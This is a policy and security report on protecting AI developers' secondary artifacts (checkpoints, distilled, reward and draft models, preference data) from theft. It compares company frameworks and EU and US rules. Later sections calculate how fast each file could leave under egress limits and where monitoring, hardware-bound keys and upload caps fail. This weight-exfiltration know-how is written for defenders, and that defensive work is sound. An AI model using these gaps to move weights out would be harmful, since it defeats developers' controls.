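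Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive. As it tightens checks on customers and defends against distillation, the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities become more expensive. This raises the recovery cost for a competitor without a stolen file, so every file that would help a competitor becomes worth more. A developer that makes distillation through an account much harder should therefore review how it protects its distilled models and checkpoints at the same time.

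### The dispute over partner data centers

Customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also build AI models. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights can be no more secure than the company hosting them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams, which should include teams at these hosts. The essay concludes that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them and is therefore probably violating its policy.

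In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that partners must implement equivalent controls. Its list includes role-based access, logical separation, audit logs, approval of access and protection against insiders. These would stop many employees of a cloud company, but it isn't clear from the list that they would stop a team acting with management's support.

An Anthropic employee in the discussion believed that the company did meet the standard. They interpreted the standard as covering partner employees who can physically reach the machines but are not authorized to access the weights. They added that the decision was not theirs and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. They doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access. A critic replied that the relevant number was how many people could reach the machines, physically or over a network,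 whether or not they were authorized.

Part of the disagreement is about who counts as an "insider". If the word includes anyone at a partner who can reach a machine that processes weights, the 2025 exclusion would remove many of those people from the standard. But Anthropic attached the definition to a line about "internal employees", so the critic's reading is more natural, and the employee seems to share it.

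The remaining question is factual and concerns controls that Anthropic and its partners keep secret. The critic hasn't shown a breach, but Anthropic hasn't published enough evidence to rule one out. An auditor with access could make progress by asking each partner how many people can reach the relevant machines without Anthropic's approval, and whether the weights stay encrypted while in use. The same questions apply to quantized copies and draft models, which run on the same machines.

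### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers also tie security mainly to capability. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls for models that reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It is unusual in naming distilled models. Its examples of covered models include incremental updates and distilled models whose capabilities rise unexpectedly. Such models go through the company's review process, but the framework doesn't require every distilled model to be protected as strongly as the flagship.

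Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that reach its warning thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google presents these as recommendations for the whole field. The framework says weights need protection because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. That reason applies equally to a late checkpoint or a quantized copy.

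Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits access to models in its two upper risk categories. For a "high-risk" model, Meta limits access to a core research team and adds protection against hacking and theft. For a "critical-risk" model, it stops development, limits access to a small number of experts, and protects the model as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. These limits apply during development, so they should cover checkpoints, although the framework doesn't list them.

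xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets a single goal, preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor. An earlier draft described the asset as "critical model information", which could include training data and reward models as well as weights. The phrase is broad enough to be useful to a security team but too vague for an outsider to check.

None of the four frameworks sets separate protection levels for base models, adapters, reward models or preference data. The companies may well have internal rules for them, because a public framework is a summary and security teams have good reason to withhold details.

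### Standards that go beyond weights

The draft SL5 standard of 2026 comes closer to covering everything a developer stores. It protects "covered models", which each organization designates, and also lists research, software and outputs as critical assets. Research could include a reward model's design, software could include verifiers and training environments, and outputs could include answers a competitor would use for distillation.

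The draft lets each organization choose its covered models, so a developer could designate its flagship but forget the helpful-only version, or leave out a distilled model because it is small. But a fixed list would soon be out of date, and a threshold based on computing power would miss small models that are dangerous. An auditor should therefore ask to see the list of designated models and the reasons for leaving others out. The draft has no legal force, and it is designed to protect against the most capable attackers, so it would be excessive for most files.

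RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights covers know-how that a file inventory can't record, such as the lessons from failed training runs. Neither document sets a protection level for each type of secondary artifact.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. The preamble mentions weights, algorithms, servers and datasets among the things a company might secure.

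The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns this duty into detailed measures. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

The Code is the most specific of these texts about copies. A signatory has to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where unreleased model parameters are stored. It must also control access to the parameters, encrypt them, and limit how many people can work with them directly. These duties last until the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so the registry must still include an old checkpoint that has been forgotten on a server.

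The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, and count the provider's later development as part of the same model. On that reading, the duties cover early checkpoints, the base model, the helpful-only version and quantized copies.

The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download. A model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task, so a developer shouldn't rely on general benchmarks to claim the exemption.

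### How the thresholds treat distilled models

A threshold based on computing power works badly for distilled models. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model like the largest in the Ministral 3 family, with 14 billion parameters and at most 3 trillion tokens, takes about 2.5 × 10²³ floating-point operations. Running the 24-billion-parameter teacher over the same text adds about 1.4 × 10²³. The total is about one twenty-fifth of the EU's threshold, not counting the compute used to train the parent model from which Mistral cut the student. A developer could therefore distil a much stronger teacher without approaching the threshold, though a model isn't dangerous merely because its teacher was.

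The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's own computing cost exceeded $5 million. If a processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the student in the example would cost about $550,000 in computing, so it would be exempt even if its teacher were a frontier model. Larger commercial siblings could well exceed the $5 million threshold.

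Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Many summaries describe the bill as it was first passed, so a developer should check the amended definition before relying on the distillation clause or its $5 million limit.

Illinois's act takes effect on the same day. For secondary artifacts, the first things to check are how the act defines a covered model and whether it requires a particular level of security or only that developers publish a description of their own security measures.

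### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The law doesn't prescribe specific controls, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how developers manage catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

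The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts. A frontier model must also be a foundation model, which is trained on broad data and designed for general output. A reward model that produces only a score arguably doesn't meet that definition, even if the developer built it from its flagship model.

Someone reading the law literally could argue that early checkpoints don't yet contain the weights of a frontier model. If a run will use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the model doesn't pass the 10²⁶ threshold until a third of the way through, so checkpoints saved before then might not count. The developer is still covered from the start, because the law includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold.

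California and the EU also have different rules for reporting a theft. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose flagship model was stolen, with no known injuries, might therefore have no duty to report the theft under that clause. Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of parameters, within five days.

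### Which secondary artifacts fall within the rules

The table gives the most natural reading of three texts. Most entries are interpretations because the texts rarely name these files. The entries assume a flagship model that exceeds every threshold.

| File | Anthropic's ASL-3 | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Unclear, since it may not need ASL-3 itself | Yes | Unclear until the run passes 10²⁶ operations |
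| Base model | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Quantized copy | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Helpful-only version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled model | Only if its own capabilities require it | Only if it poses systemic risk itself | Only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself |
| Separate adapter | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Reward model | Not stated | Probably not, unless it is built from the flagship | Probably not |
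| Preference data and verifiers | No | Not as model parameters | No |

Company policies, standards and laws mostly cover files that hold a full-size version of the flagship model, but not the files used to train it. That priority is roughly right for dangerous capabilities but less suitable for commercial value, because a set of training environments could save a competitor more than a small distilled model would.

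In the United States, trade-secret law can protect any of these files, as long as the information is valuable because it is secret and the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer therefore helps its claim by classifying preference data and limiting who can read it. But the law mainly offers a remedy after a theft, which is of little use against a foreign state or an anonymous user who has already posted the file.

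### US export controls

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied export controls directly to model weights. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open model. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

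The rule is still a useful example of how a government might define the asset. It applied to numerical parameters and took into account the computation used to produce them. It would therefore have applied to a quantized copy of a covered model, but not to preference data and probably not to a small distilled model. A developer that moves weights between countries should check for later rules and for controls on particular buyers, because the announcement ended enforcement of that rule only.

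### What outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about how these files are protected comes from the companies themselves. Under the EU Code, a signatory's safety framework needs only a high-level description of its security measures. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, quotes this provision in its framework text and marks which clauses derive from the Code and which from SB 53. An auditor can use that text to compare a company's framework with the law, but not to determine whether the company follows its framework.

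The kinds of evidence differ in what they can establish:

| Evidence | Who sees it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and risk reports | Everyone | What the company claims, and what it leaves out |
| Security certifications such as ISO 27001 | Auditors, and customers in summary | That controls exist within the scope the company chose |
| Unredacted risk reports | At Anthropic, at least 200 employees and any external reviewer | Whether the public version hides serious gaps |
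| A registry of copies under the EU Code | The company, and the EU's AI Office if it asks | Which files the company has recorded, and where |
| Direct tests by hired attackers | The company and the testers | Whether particular controls fail |

Anthropic has several certifications and hires outside testers. In May 2025 it reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just above the 5% minimum it expects ASL-3 to require. That percentage is easy to compare over time, but it doesn't measure how well the company protects its reward models.

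Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is mostly optional. Anthropic commits to a full review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research. A separate, roughly annual check covers whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether its security works. A trust that oversees the company can request a review at any time. Mowshowitz notes that the trust didn't request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

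The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can request documents and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The most useful document to request about secondary artifacts would be the company's registry of them, which the Commission could compare with storage bills and training logs. If a run saved 500 checkpoints and the registry accounts for 40, the company should have records showing that it deleted the other 460.

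## How to set a protection level for each file

No published rule sets a level for every kind of secondary artifact, so each developer has to set its own levels. Developers can use RAND's security levels as the scale, but these describe systems rather than files, so rating a file SL3 means every system holding a copy must meet SL3.

The procedure has six steps:

1. List every file and record which model it came from.
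2. Give each file the flagship's level by default.
3. Lower a file's level only on evidence that it would save a thief little and has no dangerous capability.
4. Reassess files that are valuable together.
5. Delete files that nobody needs.
6. Audit the result, and start again when a new flagship or a much better open-weight model appears.

### Recording where each file came from

Each entry in the list needs the file's type, size, bits per parameter, owner, locations and parents. A file can have several parents. A reward model, for example, comes from both a language model and a set of preference data.

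Developers need a rule for what counts as a parent. Under Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, two models are related if a chain of weight derivation connects them. Further training, distillation, quantization, merging and exact copying count as derivation. Sharing an architecture or a tokenizer does not, and neither does belonging to the same family if the developer trained each model from scratch.

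Under Cisco's rule, two models count as independent when the evidence is unclear, because a mistaken link could lead to a false licensing accusation. A security team should instead assume that a file is linked to the flagship, because a missed link could leave a copy of the flagship on a poorly guarded server, while a mistaken link would overprotect a file until someone corrects the record. Cisco's definition also covers only weights, so the list needs a separate entry to show which models a dataset or verifier helped to train.

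### Starting high and lowering on evidence

RAND's 2024 report suggests that developers could apply security measures by default to potentially risky models they haven't yet assessed. Anthropic did much the same when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, and said it might remove or adjust those protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

A file must meet two conditions before its protection level can be lowered. Its share of value must be low, measured against what a competitor could do without it. It must also stay below every dangerous-capability threshold after testers remove its refusals, train it further on the dangerous subject and give it tools such as web search. Files that can't run alone need different checks. Testers can run an adapter with the model it fits, but someone has to read a sample of the preference data.

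A developer that lowers a file's protection level should write down the reason and set a date when the lower level expires, because the file can become more valuable. A distilled model, for example, would become more valuable if the developer stopped selling its flagship model. The team that wants easier access to a file shouldn't be the one that approves the lower level.

### Egress limits and file size

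In this invented example, a developer sells access to a flagship model with 2 trillion parameters and aims to protect it at SL4. The developer also has a distilled model with 100 billion parameters, a draft model with 2 billion, a reward model with 70 billion, and a million preference records of 10 kilobytes each. An egress limit caps all traffic leaving these systems at 10 megabytes per second.

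| File | Size | Time to leave at 10 MB per second | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship at 16 bits | 4 TB | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| Flagship at 4 bits | 1 TB | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| Reward model at 16 bits | 140 GB | 3.9 hours | 39 hours |
| Distilled model at 4 bits | 50 GB | 83 minutes | 14 hours |
| Preference data | 10 GB | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Draft model at 16 bits | 4 GB | 7 minutes | 67 minutes |

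Egress limits rely on the flagship's size. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a cap on uploads might stop even a thief with full control of the servers. At 10 megabytes per second, the developer would have more than four days to notice the theft of the 16-bit flagship, but only seven minutes for the draft model. To get as much time for the draft model, the developer would have to cut the limit to 10 kilobytes per second.

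A large developer probably couldn't set the limit much lower than the example's 10 megabytes per second without delaying answers to customers. That rate allows 864 gigabytes a day. A post about compressing model outputs, *text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, and a commenter suggests 1 to 10 terabytes for each large data center. Both figures are rough guesses.

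Compressing the answers could let the developer set a lower limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) use a small language model to predict each token of an answer, so that likely tokens take fewer bits to send. The receiver runs the same small model to restore the text. With adapters trained for particular subjects, the method shrank samples of real chatbot conversations to about a tenth their original size. If all traffic compressed that well, the developer could use the 1-megabyte limit in the last column, though it would need more computing. A thief could still take the distilled model in 14 hours.

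Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the protected system. On AIME problems that the small model had failed and a stronger one could solve, this fixed 7% of the answers, compared with 11% when the small model answered its own questions. The method isn't yet reliable enough to justify a tighter limit.

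Monitoring also helps, because a thief who used the whole limit would crowd out customers' traffic and be noticed. If the developer could reliably detect any unexplained flow above 5% of the 10-megabyte limit, an undetected theft of the 16-bit flagship would take about 93 days. The distilled model would take 28 hours and the draft model just over two hours. Anthropic's preliminary limits, announced in May 2025, work partly this way, by blocking suspicious traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic adds that setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which would be useful to a developer even if the limits never stopped a theft.

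Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, acknowledge that hardware-enforced limits work only if the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Where that isn't true, their draft calls for alternative controls, but it doesn't say which ones suit small files. Several controls don't depend on size:

- Approval by two people before anyone can copy a file.
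- Encryption, with keys that only approved machines can obtain.
- A one-in-one-out rule, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends for servers that answer customers. It lets a message out only if it matches an incoming request.
- Limits on transfers between internal systems, which Brown and colleagues suggest. These reduce the chance that a small file reaches a system with weaker controls.

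Adapters are the hardest files to protect by limiting outgoing data. One example in the post on compression is a small team that sends out about 0.7 gigabytes a day in normal work. Even with a limit that low, a thief could send out an adapter of 10 to 200 megabytes in 20 minutes to 8 hours.

### Levels for the example

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that matching the flagship without any stolen file would cost a competitor $400 million. The developer allows SL3 for files worth less than 20% as much as the flagship and SL2 for those worth less than 1%, provided they have no dangerous capability. A more cautious developer would set these cut-offs lower.

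| File | Share of value carried | Dangerous capability? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship at 16 bits | 100% | Yes | SL4 |
| Flagship at 4 bits | 99% | Yes | SL4 |
| Distilled model | 10% | No, after full testing | SL3 |
| Reward model | 5% | No | SL3 |
| Preference data | 2.5% | In a few records | SL3, with those records at SL4 |
| Draft model | Under 1% | No | SL2 |

The 4-bit copy keeps the flagship's protection level because it can do nearly everything the flagship can, and a thief could steal it in a quarter of the time. A copy compressed below 4 bits would take even less time to steal and should also start at SL4.

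The distilled model qualifies for SL3 only because the flagship is on sale and the tests found no dangerous capability. It would stay at SL4 before the flagship's launch, or if further training on a single subject took it past a dangerous-capability threshold, even if it had little commercial value.

The developer built the reward model from an older, weaker language model, and open substitutes can do much of what it does. If the developer had built it from the flagship and updated all the weights, it would need SL4 protection. The preference data would save a competitor about $10 million. Some of its records contain harmful answers that the flagship generated during safety training, so the developer moves those records to a separate file protected at the higher level.

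The draft model can run alone but performs worse than free models of its size. Testers searched a large sample of its output for customers' text and hidden reasoning and found none. Rating it SL2 doesn't reduce the protection needed on the serving machines, which also hold the flagship and must meet SL4. But the rating lets engineers keep a copy on an ordinary development server, where they can try to make the draft model faster.

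### Files that are worth more together

A reward model is more useful to a thief who also has the developer's base model, because reward models often work poorly with a model from another family. Suppose the reward model and preference data together save a competitor without the base model $25 million. A competitor who had already stolen the base model would need another $120 million to match the flagship, and the two files might cut that to $70 million. They are then worth $50 million instead of $25 million, and the three files together provide 82.5% of the flagship's value.

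A developer can't test every combination, since 400 files make 79,800 pairs. A more practical approach is to ask what a thief would gain from all the files on one system, or from all the files that one administrator can read. In the example, the base model is at SL4, so any system that holds it alongside the reward model must also meet SL4. The developer can keep the reward model and data at SL3 if they are on separate systems, with different administrators, backups and encryption keys.

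Keeping the files separate mainly protects against one insider or one compromised account. A state that can defeat SL4 can probably defeat SL3 too and could take both sets of files, so raising the reward model to SL4 wouldn't help much against that attacker. It would make more sense to raise its level at the first sign that the base model has leaked, because the reward model is then worth more to anyone who downloads the leaked copy. The same is true of adapters that fit the leaked model.

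### Deleting what nobody needs

Only deletion removes a file's risk completely. Deleting old checkpoints also saves a lot of storage, since a full training checkpoint of the flagship in the example would take up about 24 terabytes. The simplest rule is to give each file an expiry date at creation and delete it on that date unless its owner gives a reason to renew. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists secure deletion among the measures for its third level of protection, and copies that expire or destroy themselves among those for its fourth.

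Deleting a file may leave copies in backups. If the developer encrypted every copy with a key used only for that file, destroying all copies of the key makes the backups unreadable too. If the developer has promised to preserve a former flagship model, it can instead keep an encrypted copy on storage with no network connection and store the key elsewhere.

### What records, signatures and keys can't prevent

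Lineage records, which trace each file to its parents, help a developer find the files that need protection. But they don't stop anyone from copying a file, and they miss any copy that nobody recorded. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that compares weights directly, could help find unrecorded relatives of a known model.

Digital signatures make a lineage record harder to falsify. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends a new signature whenever a developer makes one model from another. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), it also advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release.

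A signed record can also include claims about a file, such as which files it was derived from or its score on a test. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif proposes a record that links a quantized model to its full-precision parent and gives limits on the rounding error in each layer. A developer could add the file's protection level and expiry date to the record, and configure its storage systems to reject any file rated above the system's level.

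Signing doesn't keep a file secret, and a stolen copy of the weights runs just as well without its signature. A signature also shows only who made a claim, so a careless tester can sign a wrong result. A thief who steals a long-lived signing key can sign altered files so that they appear genuine. CoSAI describes short-lived signing certificates as an emerging way to reduce that risk.

Hardware-bound keys restrict who can use a file, and they work equally well for small and large files. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such system, the Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE. As with the confidential computing described earlier, a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. The server sends a new challenge each time so that a machine can't reuse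 old evidence. The model's builder can also withdraw access later.

This makes a copied file useless without the key, but three weaknesses remain. The system can't distinguish an approved machine from an attacker who has extracted that machine's secret key, which TEE.fail showed is possible. Approved software also has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker might combine operations that are each allowed to get data out, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Finally, withdrawing access can't recover weights that someone has already decrypted and copied.

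The technology is also young. OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but its public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Passing all 91 public checks shows only that the software follows its own rules, so a developer would still have to test the software on the machines it plans to use.

### Protecting everything alike, or only a few files

Giving every file the flagship's level permanently would be simpler than this procedure and would avoid rating mistakes, but it would slow research. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding on the most protected systems and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. A researcher who wanted to try a small change to a reward model would have to wait for the testing and signing.

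Security staff would also have less time for each decision. Suppose 200 researchers each ask for access to a protected file four times a day, and each request takes two reviewers five minutes each. The reviews would take 133 hours a day, the work of about 17 people. Those reviewers might well start approving requests without reading them.

The opposite approach is to concentrate protection on the flagship and a few other files. This costs less, and the strictest controls are easier to enforce on a few systems. Thiergart and colleagues take a version of this approach by keeping lower-risk models outside the most protected systems. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the right files in advance. RAND's 2026 report warns that developers may not be able to rely on protecting "just a few crown jewels" when valuable techniques are so easy to share. The warning is about know-how, but it also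 applies to preference data and rubrics, which reveal a developer's methods.

The experts RAND consulted for that report generally agreed that strong security was both needed and expensive, but they disagreed about whether the assets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. RAND leaves that judgment to each developer, and notes that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2.

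Starting every file at the flagship's level and lowering some after testing is better than either extreme, because an overprotected file wastes staff time only until someone corrects its rating, while a stolen file can't be recalled. But the procedure works only if reviews are quick. If a lower rating takes months to obtain, researchers will be tempted to make unofficial copies, which are less secure than a file officially rated SL2. A developer can save time by rating similar files as a group and by first reviewing the ones researchers open most often.

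### Signs that the procedure has failed

An auditor can start by picking files from storage and looking for them in the inventory, then picking entries from the inventory and looking for the files. Several findings would suggest that the procedure exists only on paper:

- Storage systems hold large files that are missing from the inventory, or files with "unknown" as the parent.
- A folder labelled "research data" contains weights.
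- Researchers keep weights on laptops or personal workstations.
- A lowered rating has no test report, or the testers left the model's refusals in place.
- Ratings haven't changed since the previous flagship, or reviewers have never refused a request to lower one.
- One account can read both the base model and the reward model.
- Staff raised the egress limit "temporarily" months ago and never restored it.
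- The key server has released keys to machines that nobody can identify.
- Someone can restore a supposedly deleted checkpoint from a backup.

A practical test can reveal failures that don't appear in records. RAND includes attempts to extract weights among its SL4 measures, and the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also requires regular tests. Testers naturally aim for the flagship, but moving 4 terabytes is likely to set off an alarm even if the other controls are weak. An auditor should also ask them to try to extract a 4-gigabyte dummy file, labelled and stored like a real secondary artifact. If it gets out and nobody notices, the egress limit was probably the developer's main defence.
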